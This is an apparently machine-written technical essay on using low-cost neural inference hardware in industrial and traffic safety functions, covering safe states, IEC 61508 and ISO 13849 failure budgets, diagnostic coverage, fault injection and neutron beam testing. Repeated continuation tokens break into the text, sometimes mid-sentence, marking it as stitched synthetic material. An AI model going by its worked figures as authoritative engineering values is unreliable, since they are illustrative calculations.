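In a factory, a safety controller connects guard switches, scanners and stop buttons to the machine's power. A typical one has two processors that compare their results, and it reads each switch through two separate contacts. It keeps the power on only while all the inputs permit it, so a broken wire or a failed processor stops the machine.

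A designer can connect a camera to the same controller and require a continuous "no person" signal before the robot may move. The robot then stops if the device hangs, but not if silent data corruption produces a wrong "no person" signal, because the controller cannot distinguish it from a correct one.

The emergency stop is the red button that a person presses after noticing danger. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, it may supplement guards and other safeguards but not replace them. On the brake-disc line, it can stop the ejector before a hand gets trapped, but it does not protect against a crack that no operator has seen.

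Automation World's *Advantech Releases Edge AI Inference System* describes the MIC-735, a new industrial AI computer that works with a separate safety controller from Fort Robotics and supports emergency stops over radio or internet-protocol networks.

### Cameras that act through a separate safety processor

The MIC-735 uses NVIDIA's IGX Thor, an industrial computing module. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a safety system built around that module. IGX Thor has 128 GB of memory, far more than the devices in a low-cost camera. But a designer could copy its separation of the neural network from the decision by using a small neural processor and a separate safety microcontroller.

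In NVIDIA's "outside-in safety" design, fixed cameras watch a work area, and a neural network detects and tracks people and vehicles. One program checks for blocked cameras and unfamiliar conditions, while another combines reports from several cameras and discards late ones. A small decision program then commands the machine to stop, change speed or continue. NVIDIA runs it on a "functional safety island", a set of processors inside the main chip. According to NVIDIA's product brief, the island has its own memory, power rail and clocks, and a separate microcontroller on the circuit board monitors faults.

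NVIDIA's main example is an automated forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's own sensors can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, which slows it to a crawl or stops it. NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* allows this onboard protection to be switched off, or "muted", only while the forklift is inside the trailer, the count of people inside is zero, and nobody is in the restricted area near the gate. If any of these conditions fails, the decision program switches the protection back on.

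The three conditions that must agree all come from the same camera software, so they are not independent channels. While the onboard sensors are muted, the network performs their safety function. The program counts people in and out as they cross a virtual line, so one missed entry leaves the count too low for as long as that person stays inside. The restricted area offers another chance to detect the person, but detection there depends on the same cameras.

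The separate processor can keep a crash in the AI software from stopping the decision program, but it can't correct a wrong count. Its isolation also depends on the installation, since the guide includes a version that runs the decision program on the main processor, or even on an ordinary PC. NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* leaves the decision logic to the company that integrates the system.

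The program's response to a serious fault, such as the loss of all the sensors, is worth copying in cheaper systems. It latches the safe state and keeps sending the command that restores the onboard protection until an external controller requests a release. It rejects that request while any fault remains, so an intermittent fault can't switch the muting on and off by itself.

### Certificates and vendors' plans

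Vendors describe these products in similar terms that mean different things. "SIL 3 capable" means that a part is suitable for a safety function up to that level if the designer does everything else correctly, but it does not guarantee that the network will detect a person.

| Item | What exists | What is still a plan or a vendor's claim |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's inspection laboratory | Accreditation from the US body ANAB | An outside certification body must still issue any final system certificate |
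| Thor chip | An inspection by TÜV SÜD for the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 | NVIDIA calls its control of random faults "compatible up to" SIL 2, or SIL 3 for the safety island |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor link | An inspection by TÜV Rheinland, in progress in June 2026 | Functional-safety certification |
| Forklift loading a trailer | A safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland | Certification of an installed system |
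| Agility's humanoid robot Digit | An agreement to use NVIDIA's laboratory | Inspection there, then outside certification |
| Advantech's MIC-735 | NVIDIA's own mark for performance, security and software compatibility | Functional-safety validation by NVIDIA's laboratory |

Advantech (2026) wrote in June that its computer "will soon achieve" the laboratory's validation. In the same announcement, Advantech calls the computer "officially certified by NVIDIA", which a hurried buyer could mistake for a safety certificate.

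News reports can overstate the certification status. All About Circuits describes the safety island as certified, where NVIDIA writes "capable". Robotics 247's *Automate 2026* (2026) refers to TÜV SÜD's certification of Halos Core, the base software, where NVIDIA's press release has "inspection". NVIDIA is also inconsistent, using both "safety certifiable hardware" and "certified hardware" in *Robotics Safety*, which refers readers to third-party documents for the exact configuration and scope. An assessor should ask for those documents and check that they cover the version on order.

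### Process safety time

Process safety time is the interval between a failure that could lead to harm and the deadline for completing the protective action. The system must detect the failure, decide what to do and bring the machine to a safe state within that time.

Suppose a camera watches a boundary 3 metres from a robot's reach, and a person crosses it at 1.6 metres a second just as the camera fails. The person could be within the robot's reach in about 1.9 seconds. If the safety controller needs 0.1 seconds to react and the robot needs 0.6 seconds to stop, about 1.2 seconds remain to detect the failure. The 5-second timeout that Kučerák and colleagues used in their experiments would be much too long.

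The same calculation applies to NVIDIA's forklift example. Every 2 seconds, a gateway program sends the decision program a heartbeat, a signal that it is still running. A worker can walk 3.2 metres in that time, or nearly 10 metres if the system waits for three missed heartbeats. The design also has a timeout for stale decisions, and the integrator has to choose both limits to suit the site.

At the crossing, a failure just before the clearance ends leaves almost no time to react. A faster check can't solve this, so the designer has to change what the controller does when it has no trustworthy answer.

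The brake-disc line has two time limits. If the ejector is 1.5 metres beyond the camera on a belt moving at 1 metre a second, the result for each casting must arrive within 1.5 seconds. But a cracked disc can't hurt a driver until it leaves the factory, so if the factory holds each shift's output until the classifier passes a test on known cracked castings, it has hours to discover persistent corruption. This doesn't help with a transient fault, which may affect a single casting and vanish before the test.

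### A safe state for each system

As designed, the brake-disc line fires its ejector only when the classifier returns "cracked". A hung device returns nothing, so every casting passes. The designer should instead fit a spring-loaded gate that sends castings to a quarantine bin unless a fresh "sound" result opens it. A 5-second hang then diverts about 10 castings, which someone can inspect again. If the fault lasts longer, the conveyor stops.

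Diverting and then stopping is the safe state for this line. A ten-minute stop reduces output by 1,200 discs but injures nobody, provided the usual guards protect the people who clear the bin. A classifier stuck on "sound" would still open the gate every time, so the line also needs the end-of-shift test and checks on the inference itself.

Traffic signals at a road junction have no safe off state, because drivers and pedestrians have to guess who goes first when the lamps go dark. Flashing is better than conflicting greens, but Western Systems, a supplier of signal equipment, describes uncertain drivers and rapidly growing queues when a junction goes into flash. Slow or blind pedestrians also lose their protected crossing time. A camera fault alone shouldn't make the signals go dark or flash while the signal controller still works.

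The safe state for the crossing is therefore normal signal operation with a fixed clearance of 15 seconds and no input from the camera. Since the controller never adds more than 5 seconds, this clearance is at least as long as any the camera could trigger. If pedestrians use the crossing 30 times an hour, traffic loses up to 150 seconds of green time per hour. Someone who walks more slowly than 0.8 metres a second needs more than 15 seconds, with or without the camera.

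The controller can also start from 15 seconds in normal operation and end the clearance early only after, say, ten consecutive "clear" results. If inference hangs, the full 15 seconds still applies without separate fault detection, and one wrong inference can't shorten it. However, the camera's results now permit a risky action, and persistent corruption could produce ten wrong results in a row, so the fixed 10-second minimum has to stay.

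### Should a network ever carry a safety function alone?

TR 5469 provides much of the case for banning AI from safety-related systems. It states that the behaviour of machine-learned functions is hard to explain, that their performance is hard to guarantee, and that training data may omit important cases. It also notes that some international standards explicitly forbid AI in these systems. Cheap hardware strengthens the case for a ban, because a flipped bit can change the network after testing is complete.

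Testing can't easily show that a camera rarely misses people. If it detects every person in *n* independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 independent trials without a miss. Consecutive images of one person aren't independent trials, since whatever hides that person in one image probably hides them in the next.

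Supporters of sole reliance answer that conventional devices can't do every job. NVIDIA argues that traditional safety methods suit structured spaces and no longer work once robots leave their cages. The forklift example partly supports this, because a sensor that can't distinguish cargo from a person keeps stopping the machine, which tempts workers to disable the sensor. A ban could also leave slow walkers worse off if a road authority rejected the crossing camera and kept the clearance at 10 seconds.

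Better statistics might partly address the objection about testing. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has announced a partnership with QuantPi, whose platform describes an AI system's behaviour with statistical guarantees and confidence limits. TÜV SÜD acknowledges that there are few established procedures for using such tests as evidence in conformity assessment.

Opponents have good replies to these arguments. NVIDIA claims that its forklift system improves both throughput and safety coverage, but its announcement gives no miss rate for the safety claim. QuantPi's method doesn't need access to a network's internal parameters, which is convenient for suppliers, but such a test on healthy hardware can't show what a corrupted weight would do. A supporter could fairly respond that laser scanners fail too. Engineers accept them because they know how often scanners fail and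 build in checks for it, and in principle they could do the same for a network.

The evidence does not yet justify relying on a low-cost inference device alone where a person could be hurt within seconds and a conventional device could prevent it, so the robot cell should keep its scanner. Banning such reliance everywhere would go too far, because some sites may have no workable conventional device. The fair comparison there is with the protection people would otherwise have. Neither invented system is in that position. The road authority can choose a fixed 15 seconds and accept the delay to traffic, and the factory can buy the sound test. If the factory decides against the test, it has to show that dangerous failures of the classifier's hardware are rare enough to meet a numerical limit.

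## Setting the permitted rate of dangerous hardware failure

Functional-safety standards limit how often the hardware that performs a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that stops the function from protecting people. The limit covers all the hardware the function needs, from the camera to the ejector or signal controller, so the inference device may account for only part of the permitted failure rate.

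### The hourly limits

The type of failure limit that IEC 61508 sets for a safety function depends on how often the function is needed. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text, that a function needed less than once a year on average has a limit on its probability of failing when needed, while one that is needed more often or works continuously has a limit on dangerous failures per hour. The pedestrian crossing may serve people 30 times an hour, and about 7 cracked castings an hour pass the brake-disc camera, so the standard would apply the hourly limits to both.

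| IEC 61508 | ISO 13849-1 | Dangerous failures per hour | The same in FIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No level | PL a | 10^−5 to 10^−4 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 1 | PL b and PL c | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | PL d | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | PL e | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 10 to 100 |

Venus Automation's *Safety Guidelines* (2024), a supplier's wall chart, gives the boundary between PL b and PL c as 3 × 10^−6 dangerous failures per hour. A road authority running 1,000 crossings could expect about nine dangerous failures a year at the upper limit of SIL 2 and about one at the upper limit of SIL 3.

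*Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul et al., 2024) gives the hardware targets for road vehicles as less than 10 FIT for ASIL D and less than 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. ISO 26262 sets no hourly target for ASIL A. The standard separately limits the share of faults that escape the built-in checks, so a low hourly rate is not enough by itself.

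The engineer chooses the level based on the risk. For machinery, according to DGUV, the umbrella body for statutory accident insurance in Germany, the choice depends on whether the injury would be permanent, whether people are in the danger zone often (for example, more than once every 15 minutes) or for long periods, and whether they could still get out of the way. A robot that can crush someone who enters often and can't escape needs PL e. If people enter only rarely and briefly, PL d is enough.

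### Undetected dangerous failures

Before using the limits, the engineer has to sort the device's failures into safe and dangerous ones, which depends on the machine around the device. On the brake-disc line, a hang is safe only with the spring-loaded gate in place. A chip supplier may know how often its product hangs, but it can't classify the hang without knowing the application.

Diagnostic coverage, *DC*, is the share of the dangerous failure rate that built-in checks detect. The rate that remains undetected is

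λ_DU = λ_D × (1 − DC)

where λ_D is the total dangerous rate. Suppose a device has 500 FIT of safe failures and 500 FIT of dangerous ones, and its checks have 90% coverage. The undetected dangerous rate is 500 × 0.1 = 50 FIT, or 5 × 10^−8 an hour, which falls in the SIL 3 band. The camera, the safety controller and the actuator then have to share the remaining 50 FIT below the upper limit.

A detected failure counts towards diagnostic coverage only if the system reacts in time. Lundteigen writes that the system must either resolve the failure quickly compared with the time available to prevent the hazardous event, or force a move to the safe state. In the robot-cell example, about 1.2 seconds were available for detection, so a nightly check of the weights would find persistent corruption far too late to count.

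In ISO 13849-1, Category 2 controls have a single working channel and rely on tests to detect its faults. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the tests must run either at least 100 times as often as people need the safety function, or immediately when they need it and in time to prevent the hazard. If workers enter a robot cell four times an hour, periodic tests must run 400 times an hour, or every 9 seconds. At that rate, only about 1 failure in 200 would be followed by someone entering before the next test.

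Coverage also has to include every dangerous fault in the device, but published figures often describe only one kind. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) tested a check that compares each activation with the range seen in normal use. They flipped single bits in the weights of three image classifiers, and the check detected more than 99% of the flips that caused a misclassification.

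Suppose a designer adds this check to the 500 FIT device, where 300 FIT of the dangerous rate comes from weights and 200 FIT comes from control logic that no check covers. The undetected rate is 3 FIT from the weights plus 200 FIT from the logic, so coverage of the whole device is about 59%. ISO 13849-1 treats this as no coverage because its lowest class starts at 60%.

The 99% coverage may not apply to the weights of a low-cost device either. Geissler and colleagues used 32-bit floating-point networks, and errors in 8-bit integer weights are smaller and more likely to stay within the normal range. The designer has to measure coverage again in the number format the device uses.

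### Why the example device can claim only SIL 2

IEC 61508-2 adds a second limit based on the safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are either safe or detected:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_S is the rate of safe failures and λ_DD is the rate of detected dangerous failures. For the example device, this gives (500 + 450) / 1,000 = 95%.

The standard also divides components into two types by complexity. A type A component has well-understood failure modes, fully predictable behaviour under fault and dependable failure data. A component that lacks any of these is type B. An inference chip runs complex software on several processors, and its maker may publish little about how it fails, so a designer should assume it is type B.

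The last factor is hardware fault tolerance, the number of dangerous faults the arrangement can suffer before it loses the safety function. For a single device it is zero. exida's *The Architectural Constraint Blind Side*, from a certification company, reproduces the limits for type B components from Table 3 of IEC 61508-2:

| Safe failure fraction | No fault tolerated | One fault tolerated | Two faults tolerated |
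|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

At 95%, the single device can claim no more than SIL 2, even though its 50 FIT falls in the SIL 3 band. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, use the same combination to illustrate a weakest-link rule, under which the lower of the two results counts. They explain that the limit stops designers from using optimistic failure rates to justify an overly simple arrangement. The device's true failure rate could be 20 times the 50 FIT estimate before it exceeded the upper limit of SIL 2.

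The designer could reach SIL 3 by raising coverage to 98%, which would leave 10 FIT undetected and bring the safe failure fraction to 99%. The designer could also add a second device, so that either one can bring the machine to its safe state.

Route 2H, an alternative in IEC 61508-2, replaces the safe failure fraction with extensive field data. It doesn't help here because it requires a function in frequent use to tolerate one fault even at SIL 2. The data would also be hard to collect. Lundteigen cites a suggestion of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which would take 1,000 devices 3.4 years. She also warns that a software or hardware upgrade can invalidate the data.

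Because the safe failure fraction is a ratio, a device can raise it by failing safely more often. If the example device had 4,500 FIT of safe failures instead of 500, its fraction would rise to 99% and the table would allow SIL 3. Its rate of undetected dangerous failures would still be 50 FIT, and it would fail five times as often overall. Lundteigen and Rausand question using the fraction to compare products, though they consider the architectural limits useful for preserving good practice.

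Bit flips that have no effect create a similar problem. exida points out that such failures don't count towards the safe failure fraction, but a supplier of neural hardware might list them as safe because so many flips leave the answer unchanged. Suppose diagnostics detect 85% of dangerous failures, leaving 75 FIT undetected. With 500 FIT of safe failures, the fraction is 92.5%, which allows a claim of SIL 2. If those 500 FIT are instead flips with no effect, the fraction falls to 85% and the limit to SIL 1. A buyer should therefore ask how the supplier counted them.

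### Design faults and model errors

The calculation covers random hardware failures, which happen at unpredictable times but at a rate engineers can estimate. A design fault, such as an undersized power supply or a compiler bug, is present from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions return. According to Lundteigen, IEC 61508 controls such faults through requirements on specification, reviews, tools and testing, which become stricter at higher SILs.

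Model errors belong with the design faults, because every healthy copy of a network misjudges the same image in the same way. They can also be far more frequent than hardware failures. If the crossing camera misses the pedestrian in 1 use out of 1,000, at 30 uses an hour, it makes 0.03 dangerous errors an hour, which is 600,000 times the 50 FIT in the example. Adding the two rates would hide any difference between a good chip and a bad one.

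Model errors still limit the safety level, even though the hardware sum leaves them out. Lundteigen and Rausand again apply the weakest-link rule, under which a function must meet the hardware, software and systematic requirements at the claimed level, and the lowest result sets the level achieved. A device with 50 FIT therefore can't give the crossing SIL 2 unless someone can show that the network detects people reliably enough.

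The standards give little help with that part. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI, because training data replaces an explicit specification and reviewers can't check a network as they would ordinary code. Her reading is stricter than the standard's text, but an assessor may well share her objections. DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI. The sum also excludes deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose the moment and repeat whatever works.

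### From hours to inferences

Fault-injection tests show how often a fault changes an inference, so engineers often want the permitted failure rate per inference too. They divide the hourly rate by the number of inferences an hour. At the crossing, 50 FIT and 36,000 inferences an hour give 1.4 × 10^−12 failures per inference. On the brake-disc line, with 7,200 inferences an hour, the same 50 FIT gives 6.9 × 10^−12.

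This conversion works for transient faults that make only one inference wrong. A single persistent corruption at the crossing could cause 36,000 wrong inferences in the next hour, and counting each one as a new failure would make a rare fault look common. The engineer should count the corruption once, when it begins, and control its duration separately.

### The Ethos-U55 study

Arm's Ethos-U55 is a small neural processor that chip makers pair with a microcontroller core in products such as security cameras and medical devices. Tyagi and colleagues assessed it against the 10 FIT target for ASIL D by simulating its detailed circuit description. In each run, they inverted the bit held in one flip-flop, a one-bit storage cell in the logic, during one clock cycle. The simulator then ran the network to the end and compared its output with that of a fault-free run.

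The team injected more than 2 million faults for each application, enough for an error margin below 1% at 99% confidence. The applications were two image classifiers, CifarNet and ResNet-18, and a speech recogniser, Wav2Letter. Each ran on four configurations of the processor, with 32, 64, 128 or 256 multiply-and-add units. To obtain absolute rates, the team combined the simulation results with published flip rates.

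The researchers assumed that the neural processor's share of the chip's failure budget equals its share of the chip's area. On a chip like the one in Tesla's self-driving computer, they put the smallest configuration's share at 0.12. The steps are:

1. 10 FIT × 0.12 = 1.2 FIT, or 1.2 × 10^−9 failures an hour.
2. At 0.3 milliseconds per inference, a processor that never pauses completes 12 million inferences an hour.
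3. 1.2 × 10^−9 / 12,000,000 = 0.1 × 10^−15 failures per inference.

The paper prints the allowance for the first configuration as 0.12 FIT, which would lead to a limit of 0.01 × 10^−15. Its final limit of 0.1 × 10^−15 is consistent only with 1.2 FIT, so the printed allowance appears to be ten times too small. The allowances for the other three configurations contain the same error.

According to the paper's results section, every configuration had a silent data corruption rate of at least 0.1 × 10^−15 per inference, which is too high for ASIL D. The introduction gives the rate as below 0.1 × 10^−15, which would meet the ASIL D limit, but the results section's figure is the one that fits the paper's conclusion. All the configurations met the looser target for ASIL B and C.

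The absolute rates warrant caution for another reason. The study uses a raw rate of 50 FIT per megabyte of flip-flops for its 16-nanometre chip. At that rate, a processor would need about 200,000 flip-flops to reach 1.2 FIT, even if every flip caused a wrong answer. Faults that begin in the logic between flip-flops would add to the total. It would be worth asking Arm how many flip-flops the smallest configuration contains before relying on the absolute figure.

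The comparison between parts of the processor doesn't depend on that figure. The traversal unit, which controls the order of the calculation, was the most vulnerable block. The block that applies the activation functions has almost the same area but was much less sensitive, because later steps often masked its errors. Protecting the largest blocks first would therefore waste silicon.

Tyagi and colleagues then estimated the effect of two protections. Duplicating a block and comparing the outputs detects errors, and hardening a flip-flop makes it less likely to flip.

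| Protection | Extra area | ASIL D limit in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicating almost every block | About 100% | Met |
| Hardening the flip-flops in every block | About 60% | Narrowly missed |
| Duplicating some blocks and hardening others | 38% in the abstract, "as low as 53%" in the results | Met |

Every configuration that met the limit with the least additional area duplicated the traversal unit and the weight decoder. The largest version of the processor needed duplicates of most of its blocks. Someone buying a finished chip can't choose which blocks to duplicate, but can ask the supplier which ones have protection.

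The study's most important limitation is its assumption that error-correcting codes or parity checks protect all the memory, which leaves out flips in stored weights and activations. If a cheap device held YOLOv8n's 3.35 MB of weights in unprotected memory that flipped as often as the study's flip-flops, flips in the weights would occur at about 168 FIT. That is 140 times the 1.2 FIT allowance, although many of the flips would be harmless. The study also leaves out crashes, on the grounds that they are easier to detect, and assumes that duplication catches every error.

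The area share, 12 per cent of a large car chip, also seems high for a processor designed to accompany a microcontroller, and a smaller share would make the limit stricter. ISO 26262 applies its 10 FIT target to everything that could violate a vehicle's safety goal, whereas the study allots all 10 FIT to one chip.

The per-inference limit doesn't transfer to a slower system either. The crossing runs 10 inferences a second instead of 3,333, so the same 1.2 FIT would allow about 3.3 × 10^−14 per inference, about 330 times more. A supplier who quotes a rate per inference should also state the assumed number of inferences per hour.

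### A budget for the brake-disc line

On the brake-disc line, the harm comes from cracked discs that leave the factory. Their number depends on how often failures begin and how long they last, but an hourly failure rate measures only how often they begin. A better budget is the number of cracked discs that pass inspection (escaped defects) per million castings.

A million castings take about 139 hours to inspect and include 1,000 cracked ones. If the network misses 2% of those, model errors alone let 20 discs per million through. Now suppose hardware failures that leave the classifier stuck on "sound" begin at a rate of λ an hour and last *T* hours on average. The classifier is stuck for a fraction λ × *T* of the time, and every cracked casting passes during that time. The escapes per million are therefore

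E = 1,000 × λ × T

If the factory allows the hardware one escaped disc per million, λ × *T* must not exceed 0.001. If the test runs at the end of each eight-hour shift, a failure lasts four hours on average, and λ can be as high as 250,000 FIT, which is 25 times the upper limit of SIL 1. Without the test, a failure might last 4,000 hours, or about 24 weeks of continuous production, and the limit drops to 250 FIT, which is inside the SIL 2 band.

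The formula also shows that money is better spent on the sound test than on a more reliable chip. If a device has 500 FIT of these failures and is tested every shift, they let through 0.002 defective discs per million, while model errors let through 20. The sound test would reduce those 20 to 2, if it and the model miss different castings, whereas a more reliable chip would make almost no difference. Transient faults matter even less, because each affects one casting and 999 castings in 1,000 have no defect anyway.

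A supplier can't use the classifier's 2% miss rate to claim SIL 1. The SIL 1 band that allows a failure probability between 1% and 10% each time applies to functions needed less than once a year, and the line needs its classifier about seven times an hour. The band also doesn't cover model errors, which cause the 2% miss rate.

Without a shift test, a single failure releases about 28,800 cracked discs, even though the long-run average per million stays within the permitted limit. The factory should therefore set a second limit on the number of cracked discs that one failure can release. With the shift test, one failure releases about 58.

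## Measuring how often chance faults change the output

To compare a device with its budget, an engineer needs to know how often hardware faults occur and what share of them change the answer. Multiplying the two gives the rate of wrong answers. If flips occur in YOLOv8n's unprotected weights at 168 FIT, as estimated earlier, and 1 flip in 100 makes the network misjudge an image, those weights contribute about 1.7 FIT.

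Flipping bits in software measures the share of faults that change the output, not how often faults occur, and it covers only the parts of the system that software can reach. Simulating the circuit extends this measurement to the control logic. Testing a finished chip in a neutron beam measures the complete rate at which faults change the output, but only for faults that neutrons cause.

### Flipping bits in software

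The tester first runs the network on a set of images without faults and stores the scores. A program then picks a weight or an activation at random, flips one of its bits, runs the images again and compares the scores with the stored ones. Researchers call a corruption tolerable if the scores change but the winning class stays the same, and critical if the class changes. The program then restores the bit and picks another.

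Simulating faults in software needs only an ordinary computer, so a designer can do it before buying any hardware. It also shows exactly which bit caused each wrong answer. But testing every combination of faults is rarely possible. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, give the example of finding the five most fragile layers in a network of 153. There are about 654 million possible sets of five layers, and testing each on 1,000 images at 50 images a second would take more than 400 years.

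A program that injects faults by editing only the model's weights and activations can't corrupt the program counter, the register that holds the address of the processor's next instruction. It also can't reach the scheduler that divides work among the arithmetic units, or the buffers between memories. A real fault in the program counter could make the chip skip a layer or hang, and this kind of test can't measure how often that happens.

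Injecting only single bit flips can also underestimate the share of critical errors. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, exposed GPUs to a neutron beam and then tried to reproduce the errors in software. They injected four kinds of fault into the object detector YOLOv3: a single flipped bit, a random value, random values across a group of 32 parallel calculations, and zeros across such a group. The mixture of all four produced about the same share of critical errors as the beam. Single flips alone gave a share 3.53 times lower with 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8.66 times lower with 32-bit ones.

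The match between the software tests and the beam results is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team ran the software tests on images that had already produced critical errors in the beam. Those images may be unusually prone to errors. The comparison between single flips and the mixture is more reliable, since both used the same images.

Results also depend on how the network stores its numbers. Huang and colleagues describe two earlier studies, one in which accuracy dropped sharply when 1 bit in 10 million was wrong, and another in which it began to fall only above 1 in 100,000. In the weights of YOLOv8n, those rates correspond to about 3 and 268 flipped bits. Huang and colleagues consider both results correct and attribute the gap mainly to different ways of converting the networks to low-precision numbers. In their 8-bit model, doubling the format's range of values doubles the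 average damage from a flip. A supplier who quotes a tolerable bit error rate should therefore also state the number format and its range.

### Sensitive bits, layers and networks

In *FKeras*, Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) flipped every weight bit, one at a time, in four small networks. Three compress data from a particle detector and the fourth classifies everyday images. The team called a bit sensitive if flipping it changed the network's error at all.

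| Network | Weight bits | Share that is sensitive | Number that are sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small compressor | 10,240 | 100% | 10,240 |
| Medium compressor | 12,720 | 63.5% | 8,080 |
| Large compressor | 61,344 | 6.5% | about 4,000 |
| Image classifier | 459,520 | 82.72% | about 380,000 |

The large compressor has six times as many bits as the small one but fewer than half as many sensitive bits. If every bit is equally likely to flip, the large compressor would have fewer harmful flips, even though more of its bits would flip in total. The image classifier shows that larger size alone doesn't guarantee fewer harmful flips.

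Pruning, which removes weights that contribute little, could make a network more or less resistant to chance faults. A pruned network has fewer bits for a fault to hit, but the removed weights may have been the harmless ones, so a larger share of the remaining bits could be sensitive. The number of sensitive bits matters more than their share, and the designer should measure it before and after pruning.

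Bit position has a large effect. In the medium compressor, flips of the top bit caused 71% of the total added error. A standard approximation helps to explain why. If a flip changes a weight by Δ*w*, the network's error changes by about

Δ*L* ≈ *g* × Δ*w* + ½ × *h* × Δ*w*²

Here *g* is the slope of the error as the weight changes, and *h* is the error's curvature. Training pushes the slope towards zero, so the curvature often matters more. Each step up in bit position doubles Δ*w* and quadruples the curvature term. The approximation is rough for large changes but useful for deciding which bits to test first.

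Weng and colleagues ranked the bits by curvature and compared the ranking with the measured damage. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, the curvature ranking scored 0.61 for the medium compressor. Taking all the top bits first, then the next bits down, scored 0.57, so a designer with little time could use that simpler order and get a ranking almost as accurate.

Early layers are often more sensitive than later ones. In the medium compressor, flips in the convolutional layer at the front generally did more damage than flips in the layer after it. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) describes the same tendency in tests that emulated radiation on a Jetson Xavier NX. One likely reason is that a convolutional layer applies each weight across the whole image, so one wrong weight affects many activations.

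It is less certain how much resilience differs between layers. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which it varied by up to 2,781 times and another that reached a different conclusion. Turco, in *Enhancing AI Systems Safety and Reliability*, reports that faults also spread differently through identical architectures trained in different frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow. A published ranking of layers is a reasonable starting point, but the designer should repeat the test on the converted network that the device will run.

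### Simulating the circuit

Tyagi and colleagues' study of the Ethos-U55 used circuit simulation, which works from the chip's design files. The design includes the program counter and the scheduler, so the simulation can inject faults into them too.

The main obstacles are speed and access. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite an estimate that evaluating one matrix-multiplication set-up on a GPU in this way would take 480,000 hours, or 55 years. A small neural processor is much easier to simulate, but a company that buys finished chips rarely has the design files. It has to ask the supplier what the results were and which parts of the chip the simulation covered.

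*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* shows what a well-resourced supplier can learn by simulating faults. Researchers at NVIDIA and Duke University simulated permanent faults in the logic of a reduced model of a data-centre GPU. They tested 63 short programs, which took more than three million simulator hours.

About half of the corrupted values were zeros, often because a control fault had stopped a calculation from running. Only 1.01% were infinities or "not a number" markers, so a check for only these would miss nearly all the corrupted values. Faults in the control logic often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a processor core's output, while faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted less.

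The simulated faults changed low bits more often than high ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* attributes this partly to the simpler logic that handles exponents. This gives some support to tests that flip only low bits, such as those in *AFarePart*, if they are meant to imitate defects in floating-point arithmetic circuits rather than neutron strikes on memory.

### Putting a chip in a neutron beam

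A beam test uses the real chip and program. The tester mounts the board in front of the beam and runs the network repeatedly on images with known results. A computer outside the beam compares each output with the stored result. If the program stops responding, the computer restarts it, and if that fails, a remote switch cuts the board's power.

The ChipIR facility in Britain and LANSCE in the United States produce neutrons with a similar range of energies to those in the atmosphere. ChipIR delivers about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre each second, while the natural rate at sea level is about 13 per square centimetre an hour. One second in the beam therefore matches about 31 years of exposure at sea level. Testers keep the error rate below about 1 in 1,000 runs so that two neutrons seldom affect the same run.

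The result is a cross-section:

σ = *N* / Φ

where *N* is the number of errors and Φ is the fluence, the total number of neutrons that passed through each square centimetre. The cross-section is the area of an imaginary target on which every hit causes an error. Multiplying it by the natural neutron rate gives the field failure rate.

1. Suppose the tester counts 10 errors after 10^10 neutrons per square centimetre, which takes about 48 minutes at ChipIR.
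2. The cross-section is 10 / 10^10 = 10^−9 cm².
3. At 13 neutrons per square centimetre an hour, the error rate is 1.3 × 10^−8 an hour, or 13 FIT.

The neutron rate rises with altitude, so the same chip would have 52 FIT at a mountain junction where the rate is four times the sea-level figure. Alpha particles also cause faults on top of this figure, which a neutron beam test doesn't measure.

A beam test also gives little information about where in the chip each fault began. Hari, Rech and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*, deal with this by combining a beam test with software injection. They first ran short programs in the beam, each repeating one type of instruction, and recorded how often and in what way its result came out wrong. They then injected the same kinds of errors into complete applications. In simplified form, their estimate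 is

FIT = *s* × Σ (*f* × *r* × *p*)

The sum covers every instruction type and every kind of error. In each term, *f* is the instruction's share of the program, *r* is the error rate measured in the beam, *p* is the probability that the error changes the program's output, and *s* adjusts for how fast the chip issues instructions.

This could save a camera supplier a lot of beam time, because the supplier would test the chip once and repeat only the software part after retraining the network. However, Hari and colleagues worked on GPUs with error-correcting memory switched on and focused on the circuits it doesn't protect. An estimate for a cheap device with unprotected memory would need another term for bit flips in the weights and activations.

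### Neutron results for neural networks

GAP8 is a low-power processor from GreenWaves with eight small cores and a ninth that manages them. Like many chips in cheap cameras, it has no floating-point hardware. In *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and Sentieys (2022) ran five programs on it at ChipIR, including a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits.

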